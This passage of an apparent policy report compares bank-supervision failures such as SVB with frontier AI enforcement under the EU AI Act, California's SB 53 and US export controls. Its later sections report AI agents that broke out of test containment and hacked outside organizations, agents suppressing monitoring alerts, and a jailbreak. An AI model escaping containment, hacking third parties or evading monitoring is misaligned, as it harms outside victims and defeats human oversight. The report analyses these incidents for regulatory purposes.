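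More banks failed in the states where state examiners were most lenient, and a bank that its state examiners treated especially gently was more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, with local unemployment the strongest factor, and to state agencies' lack of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, listed capture by the industry among the explanations, so the causes are less certain than the gap in ratings.

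The banks in this study were mostly small, and examiners took turns only at those with good ratings. But an official who worries that strictness will hurt the economy will probably worry more at a giant bank than at a small one. This kind of leniency isn't quite capture, because the state examiner is protecting part of the public, local borrowers and workers, at the expense of whoever pays when the bank fails. Rules on job offers wouldn't prevent it, but a second examiner from an agency with a different constituency might at least reveal it.

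### Do strict examiners get hired?

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used 34,064 careers from a professional networking website and found that more officials left banking regulators for the private sector in places and years with many severe enforcement actions. Those who worry about the revolving door expect officials to go easy on banks in the hope of a job, but if banks rewarded leniency, we would expect fewer officials to leave when their agencies were being strict.

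Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation better. Officials learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to banks, which need it most when enforcement is tough. The danger then is that officials will favor needlessly complex rules. But the comparison covers whole agencies in whole states, so it can't rule out that one examiner went easy on one bank and got a job there. An agency could also be strict with most banks and gentle with the one that hires the most people. Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is somewhat naive.

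Bank regulators' careers do show that agencies struggle to keep their best-educated staff. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Losing someone who has just learned how a developer works may harm a frontier AI regulator more than any favor that person did the developer before leaving.

### Silicon Valley Bank

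Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose quickly in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

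The San Francisco Fed had been supervising SVB throughout, and its staff had found a great deal wrong:

- In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about how it planned for a shortage of cash, but still rated its cash position satisfactory.
- In May 2022 they issued three findings that required immediate attention, on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022 they lowered the bank's management rating and started drafting a memorandum of understanding.
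- In November 2022 they issued their first finding on its exposure to interest rates.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The memorandum was still a draft after seven months.

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure. The review put the bank's own managers first among the causes (Federal Reserve, 2023). It also concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the weaknesses they found. Supervisors had noticed the bank's exposure to interest rates in earlier examinations but had made no formal finding about it. The bank's own models had shown a problem, and in 2022 its managers changed the assumptions until the models showed a smaller one.

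The response was slow partly because the bank grew faster than its supervision. When it passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, it moved to a new team that applied stricter standards, and that team spent months getting to know it. Under changes the Fed made in 2019, the bank also faced lighter requirements than the very largest banks. According to the review, stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

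The other reason Barr gave was a change in attitude. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called this the most interesting part of the review and also the most nebulous. The change is hard to trace to any written order. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's post until 2021, rejected the account, and Barr had an interest in blaming his predecessor. Barr took over in July 2022, as KQED noted, so all seven months of drafting happened under him, and the habit of waiting for more evidence apparently continued after Quarles left.

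SVB's supervisors criticized the bank often and in writing, but they did not impose significant consequences when it left the criticism unanswered. Nobody has produced evidence that the bank won them over with favors or jobs. GAO's *Bank Supervision* had found incomplete procedures for escalating supervisors' concerns in 2019, four years before the bank failed.

### Fewer findings, by design

Since 2025 American regulators have moved toward issuing fewer findings rather than escalating them faster. Michelle Bowman, who took over from Barr in June 2025, argues that supervisors had focused too much on paperwork and lost sight of the risks that cause banks to fail. That autumn the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by a bank's procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut supervision and regulation staff at its Washington headquarters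 by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit formal findings mostly to breaches of the law and problems that could cause material financial harm.

SVB gives this argument some support. Its supervisors issued dozens of findings, many of them about governance, but did not issue one about interest-rate risk until four months before the bank failed. A shorter list might have made the main danger easier to see. But weak governance was also the earliest sign that the bank couldn't manage its risks, and an examiner who must show likely financial harm before acting will usually have to wait until the harm is close.

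In November 2025 the Fed also changed the rule on which large banks count as "well managed" and so avoid limits on expansion. A bank can now keep that status with a deficient grade in one of the three areas the Fed rates. SVB had one deficient grade, for governance, in August 2022 and would have kept the status under the new rule. Barr, who was still on the Fed's board, opposed the change.

### Information or will?

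Supervisors mostly had enough information to act sooner than they did. Before 2008, they gave presentations on the risks. At Goldman Sachs, they knew about the Santander deal before it closed, although they may not have had the power to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank is the most mixed case. Its supervisors underestimated the danger from interest rates, but by mid-2022 they knew enough about the bank's management to justify a formal order.

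Many officials wanted to do more, so it would be misleading to blame a "lack of will" on individuals. In each case, an official who wanted to act had to persuade colleagues, managers and lawyers, while inaction needed no one's approval. Long relationships with the bank and ordinary caution about being wrong made this worse, and more access to the bank would have done little about either.

Congress tried to remove this discretion in 1991 by requiring regulators to take set steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels, whatever they think of its managers. The rule didn't help with SVB, because accounting rules let the bank leave most of its bond losses out of its reported capital, which looked healthy until the bank's last week. An automatic trigger needs a reliable measure, and no one has a measure of an AI model's safety that is even as reliable as bank capital.

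A deadline would not need such a number. If a firm hadn't fixed a formal finding by the agreed date, the matter would move up a level unless a senior official signed a written reason for waiting. Officials could still be patient, but someone would be accountable for the delay. Examiners might respond by writing fewer formal findings and making more informal recommendations, which have no deadline. The agency would therefore have to count those too, as GAO has been asking the OCC to do since 2019.

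## The European AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use a full enforcement pyramid with frontier developers, from a friendly conversation to a ban on selling a model. It exercises these powers through its AI Office, which had used only the lower levels by early December. The office's most important case concerned incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed themselves.

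### The levels in the AI Act

The base of the enforcement pyramid is a voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission published the final version in July 2025 as a tool for complying with the AI Act (MLex, *AI model providers see final draft of EU AI Act's code*, 2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can also comply in other ways. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers and officials also talk informally at this level, and the formal powers begin above it.

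| Level | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice and dialogue | Advise developers and hear about problems informally | Since 2025 |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | August and October 2026 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint experts to test it | None announced |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Make a developer correct a breach or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
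| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The articles don't list the sanctions quite in order of severity. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, but losing the European market for its best model in the middle of a race might cost it more, which would make market restriction the most severe sanction. Fines can come at any level, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

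A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission must consider these, and any commitments made under the code, when it sets a fine, so they can lower the fine. Kaplow and Shavell would also recommend a set discount for developers that report their own violations, as American aviation and pollution regulators offer. The Act sets no such discount, so officials may be lenient with a developer that comes forward, but it can't count on that.

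The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including access to its weights, the numbers that training produces. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging of their activity, which stops the developer from learning what they tested.

The Commission chooses any outside experts itself, so unlike the auditors in Gujarat, they don't get their work from the company they evaluate. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, but it can still appoint those who have. This is probably realistic, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of those who can have worked with a developer.

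The regulation also lets the Commission skip levels. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and early evidence of a breach. Baldwin and Black's objection that an agency may not have time to start with persuasion is therefore much weaker here.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer gave it misleading information or broke its commitments. But it generally has to impose any fine within five years of the conduct, according to the full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page. A developer that hid a fault for long enough could therefore escape punishment, as Tepco probably did for its oldest falsifications.

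### The cooperative year

The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the EU, calls the approach in that year "very cooperative".

That year, officials had to rely on whatever access developers volunteered, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities. Talks about Anthropic's Mythos model, which had raised fears about hacking, were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings, according to Sharecast News (2026).

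Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as responding that once the AI Office's enforcement powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

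Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic had offered the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before August. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this, since a firm that knows a demand is coming may as well agree to a request. But Anthropic may have had other reasons. Governments worried about hacking would have wanted the model for their own defense, and OpenAI had already made a similar offer. It's hard to say how much the approaching enforcement powers influenced Anthropic's decision.

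On paper, the Commission had another way to learn about problems during that year. In August 2025 MLex reported that the Commission was relying on a panel of independent scientists to alert it to possible violations. But the Commission didn't announce the panel's members until June 2026, so for ten of the twelve months the panel had nobody to raise an alert (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

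### Two disclosures in July

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins at three other organizations.

Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On July 31, however, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

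Both accounts could be honest, because the companies may have told the Commission without anyone telling members of Parliament. But the officials also had a reason to appear well informed, since their new powers would begin in two days. Neither account gives the amount of notice. An hour's notice before publication would have been little more than a courtesy, while a week's would have given officials time to question the company before it settled on a public version of events. Goldman Sachs also told its supervisors about the Santander deal in advance, but too late for them to do much about it.

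One official said that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would then see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". Officials at the base of the pyramid are supposed to talk this way, patiently but hinting at the next step.

### Two rounds of requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

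Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, lists some of the AI Office's questions. The office asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how they monitor use after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations. The last question is useful because officials can compare the answer with what the evaluators remember. At Peach Bottom, the crucial information came from contractors whose warnings the company's managers had ignored.

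Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology policy, said the Commission hadn't sent the safety and security requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If those developers had already answered the questions, this is responsive regulation. But a developer might also avoid awkward questions by staying on friendly terms with the Commission. Developers can be fined for a misleading answer to a formal request, but probably not for a vague answer in a meeting.

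The Commission didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened. It could have published a list of the developers it left out, with a one-sentence reason for each. GAO similarly asked American bank examiners to record why they had dropped a finding.

The requests about the July incidents came after the August round, though press reports make the two rounds easy to confuse. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the later requests on October 14. That day Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin about requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August round, without naming any company.

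The clearest evidence of when the AI Office sent the incident requests is the European Commission's notice *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. According to the notice, the panel contributed questions to the requests after a special meeting on October 9, so at least part of the requests must be later than that. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg also dates them to October. If Euronews was right that the AI Office had already sent them by October 14, they went out within five days of the meeting.

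OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews account relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office therefore moved both companies up one level of the enforcement pyramid, about ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took longer to issue their memorandum, but ten weeks still seems a long time to send a letter.

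In its October requests, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Asking for every case made concealment riskier. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer without having to prove that the omitted breach was itself illegal, though the AI Office first has to find out about the breach.

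On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings is the first legal step toward a fine. The Commission would then have to send each company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response.

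### Does the Act cover a failed test?

Any proceedings would have to deal with the Act's definition of general-purpose models, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers argued in October that the Act did not cover them, Constantin reported. If they are right, the AI Office has no breach to punish, however serious the incidents were.

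Virkkunen disagrees, and on October 9 she called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg more specifically that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Guidance from the European Commission states that these duties extend to a model's autonomous capabilities, but describes the Commission's thinking about AI agents as preliminary.

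The Commission's case may depend heavily on whether each model was already on the European market, since the exemption applies only to models that aren't. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship was one of the two models involved in the company's incident. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, it would have difficulty describing further tests as research before release. The Commission would have a harder case over a model still in development, so it could win on one model and lose on the other in the same incident.

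Either reading has a drawback for honest reporting. If the exemption applies, developers can describe failed tests without fear of a fine, but they don't have to describe them at all. The AI Office would also have little power over internal tests and unreleased models, where the theory predicts the least honesty. If the exemption doesn't apply, a frank report of a failed test could become evidence for a fine.

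The Commission's reading seems better for the public, because four organizations that had no part in developing the models had their systems broken into. But it would work much better with a published promise of lower fines for developers that report quickly. Without that promise, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise saying as little as possible.

The same uncertainty affects how much credit OpenAI and Anthropic deserve for telling the Commission about the break-ins in July. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The companies volunteered the information only if that duty didn't cover the break-ins.

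### About three people per developer

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, including more than 40 in its safety unit. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit's size at 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had twelve developers with models above the EU's computing threshold. If the safety unit divided 40 people equally among them, each would get about three, compared with 13 on the New York Fed's average team at a large financial firm. The AI Office could concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, but it would still be short of people if it had to evaluate several models at once while reading replies from more than 30 companies.

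The scientific panel makes up some of the difference. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, it has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They can also carry out evaluations for the Commission. They met on October 9 to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, and their questions went into formal requests. But the members have other jobs, so they can't follow one developer every day, as supervisors follow a bank, and would be less likely to notice if a new model behaved slightly differently from the developer's earlier ones.

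The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists "innovation and adoption" as part of his role, along with testing. The AI Office therefore promotes the technology it regulates, as the ministry in charge of Japan's nuclear regulator did. Nobody has shown that this dual role has affected the AI Office's decisions, but it is a reason for outsiders to watch them.

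### Who else can complain

The AI Office launched three reporting channels when its powers began, and together they offer a limited form of tripartism:

- Anyone can use the complaint tool, but it covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model.
- People who work with a provider can use the whistleblower tool to report violations by providers of AI systems or general-purpose models.
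- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's developer through a separate channel.

The channels give public interest groups none of the powers that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for them. The Commission has to hear a company building on the model before it closes proceedings that began with that company's complaint, but the implementing regulation gives no such right to a consumer group or a whistleblower. The company may know a lot about the model's faults, but it depends on the developer for access and may not want to complain.

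Outsiders can still check whatever developers have to publish. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for the public summaries of training data that the Act requires. Its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes summaries so hard to find that the researchers came across some by accident. The lab is sharing its findings with the AI Office. This saves officials some work, but the lab can't check in the same way whether a model broke out of a test last month.

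Whistleblowers could report failed tests, and the tool for them is probably the most valuable of the three. But most of the people who know about such failures at the leading developers work in the United States, where a European promise of confidentiality may do little to protect someone whose employer identifies them as the source.

The Commission also set up a 174-member Advisory Forum. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* reported that it includes industry as well as academics and civil society. The forum therefore gives companies another way to be heard and isn't a guardian against capture in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense. Members of the European Parliament have probably been more effective outsiders so far. Benifei's complaint put public pressure on the AI Office before it had sent any formal requests.

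### How much the July disclosures prove

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly disclosed their incidents before the Commission could fine anyone, and both voluntarily gave it documents. This fits the prediction that developers will find honesty worthwhile if they expect to deal with an agency for years. But the four outside organizations that were victims could have noticed the intrusions and traced them, so detection was likely, and concealment would have been unwise even for a company that didn't care about its relationship with the Commission. The companies may also have been thinking of their customers or of American reporting duties.

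The documents the companies volunteered are less encouraging. The AI Office thought it needed more, though it hasn't explained what was missing. The companies may have held back embarrassing material, or they may have answered in good faith without knowing what officials wanted. The formal requests should make it easier to tell which, because a company that has been told what officials want can't claim it didn't know.

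Fines for OpenAI and Anthropic could discourage other developers from reporting breaches. Borak mentions that Meta's models had also been involved in a hacking incident, but the Commission has named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the October requests. It may have a good reason for this, but if it fines the two companies that spoke up first and never asks their rivals about similar failures, a developer that discovers a breach next year will be slower to report it. The AI Office could avoid this by asking every frontier developer to disclose all its containment breaches.

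The evidence on capture is thinner. Officials had a friendly year with the developers and spared some of them a formal letter, which is consistent with capture. But they also rejected the documents that two of those developers offered and began asking binding questions within weeks of getting the power to do so, which is inconsistent with it. The familiarity that worried Ayres and Braithwaite takes longer than four months to develop, and the AI Office has yet to make a decision that would cost a developer much money.

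The next breach that harms no outsider will be a better test of honesty, because only the developer will know about it. The replies to the October requests may already describe such breaches. The AI Office hasn't published the replies, but even a count of the previously undisclosed breaches in them would be informative.

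## The United States and Britain: transparency laws, voluntary testing and case-by-case intervention

OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California obtained this count, which is the kind the AI Office could publish, during an investigation that led to a lawsuit. No authority in the United States or Britain has a full enforcement pyramid for frontier developers, so officials have had to use the levels they have.

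| | California | US federal government | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, subpoenas | Mostly voluntary testing | Voluntary testing |
| **Milder sanctions** | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | None designed for frontier models | None |
| **Most severe sanction** | Court orders under general laws | Export controls that can take a model off the market | None |

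### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

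Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office. These summaries could be the most useful part of the law, since developers can easily hide problems with unreleased models. But the developer both makes the assessment and writes the summary, and the office has no inspectors to check it.

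Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is generous compared with the 24 hours American airlines have to disclose any violation if they want to avoid a penalty.

The law's definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadlines. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents may not have been reportable. This is a serious gap if the aim is to learn from small failures before a large one happens.

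SB 53 resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no public agency has to approve the company's rules first. A developer can therefore write less demanding rules to lower its risk of breaking them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois appears to be the third state with a frontier law; two of its legislators joined colleagues from New York and California in a September statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026).

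### A penalty worth 40 minutes of revenue

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines on large developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The law's heavier duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so the maximum fine equals roughly 40 minutes of its sales. The EU's 3 percent limit would allow a fine of about $390 million. If a safety test would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost OpenAI 1 percent of that week's revenue, skipping the test would save the company $2.5 million,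 more than the maximum fine for a single violation.

Small penalties can still work, as OSHA's fines of a few hundred dollars seem to have done in American factories. But OSHA fined factories often, while California doesn't seem to have sought any penalties under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months.

### The complaints about OpenAI's frameworks

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

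OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release rather than in the report that came with it.

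The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There seems to have been no public decision on the complaint, so other developers still don't know whether they can interpret an unclear promise in their own favor. An agency that approved frameworks in advance could have settled the question with a letter.

In May OpenAI published another document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second complaint from the Midas Project, which found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older framework, which has no category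 for loss of control. The company said it was confident that it complied with the law and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

The second complaint looks stronger because it depends less on interpretation. Anyone can check whether a published report contains the tiers that the developer promised in its published framework. Both complaints show that outsiders can do some of the state's work under a transparency law, at very little cost. But outsiders can only compare documents, and the watchdog has no right to sue under SB 53 if the Attorney General does nothing.

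### California sues under older laws

California did act on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and added that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

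These are general laws that long predate frontier AI. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court left in place about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, partly under the same law, by counting a very large number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to how the company operates. Such an order could be a far more serious sanction than anything in SB 53.

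California's account of the investigation counts against the idea that repeated dealings encourage honesty. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and had published detailed technical and independent reports. The state is OpenAI's opponent in court, so its account may be unfair, but the European AI Office had separately judged the documents OpenAI volunteered to be insufficient.

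According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The July disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of honesty, because the victim already knew.

The suit may lead OpenAI's lawyers to advise the company to disclose less. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. The complaint also includes the number of incidents OpenAI admitted to investigators. Mining companies in New South Wales trained their staff to say less after similar prosecutions. California could reduce this effect by promising lower penalties for incidents that developers report unprompted, but SB 53 doesn't do so.

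A developer also has to deal with authorities outside California. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) describes 15 states' demand for answers about the break-in. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentioned a probable escalation of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several developers. One authority's patience helps a developer much less if another can sue over the same disclosure.

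Campaign groups have also gone to court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. This is close to the right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups, except that these groups don't have access to the regulator's files. Private plaintiffs suing under this law must also show that they lost money or property, although the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that staff time spent responding to a threat can count.

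California had more influence when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure from a business controlled by a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed only after OpenAI made 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes the restructuring, the most important concession is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions. The FAA similarly gained influence over Boeing because Boeing needed its permission to build more aircraft. But a restructuring gives regulators this influence only once, and AI companies release models every few months.

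### How Washington took two models offline

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint's summary doesn't give examples, but the group was probably referring in large part to the events of that June.

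Early in June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary system in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Department of Commerce used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can sell abroad, to make Anthropic cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days earlier. The Commerce order covered foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

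According to a letter from five Democratic senators in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the department cited an undisclosed security concern. The concern later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely.

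Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI did this at the government's request but objected to making the arrangement permanent. The company released the model more widely in July. That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had started deciding which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases.

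So the public record supports "unspecified criteria" better than "regularly". It contains one order that withdrew two models after release, one release that a company restricted on request, and an anonymous account of wider control. Officials may have stopped other releases in private. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

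### A top sanction without a ladder

The United States used a top sanction against Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, and reversed the decision in 18 days. It had seemed doubtful that any government would dare to do this when there were so few developers. The order was easier to use than closing the company would have been, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to its rivals. The experience may also have made OpenAI more willing to accept a request two weeks later. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect that effect, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

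Severe powers are supposed to make firms more cooperative because firms know how to avoid them. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the export-control order on Anthropic's response to the government's concerns and said that response had damaged trust. If that is right, officials were punishing Anthropic's attitude rather than the flaw itself, which is roughly what responsive regulation recommends. But the official gave this reason after the order, and no published rule specifies what response would have been good enough.

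David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's technology council, told reporters that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. A rival developer could conclude from this that it is safer not to warn the government about a dangerous capability.

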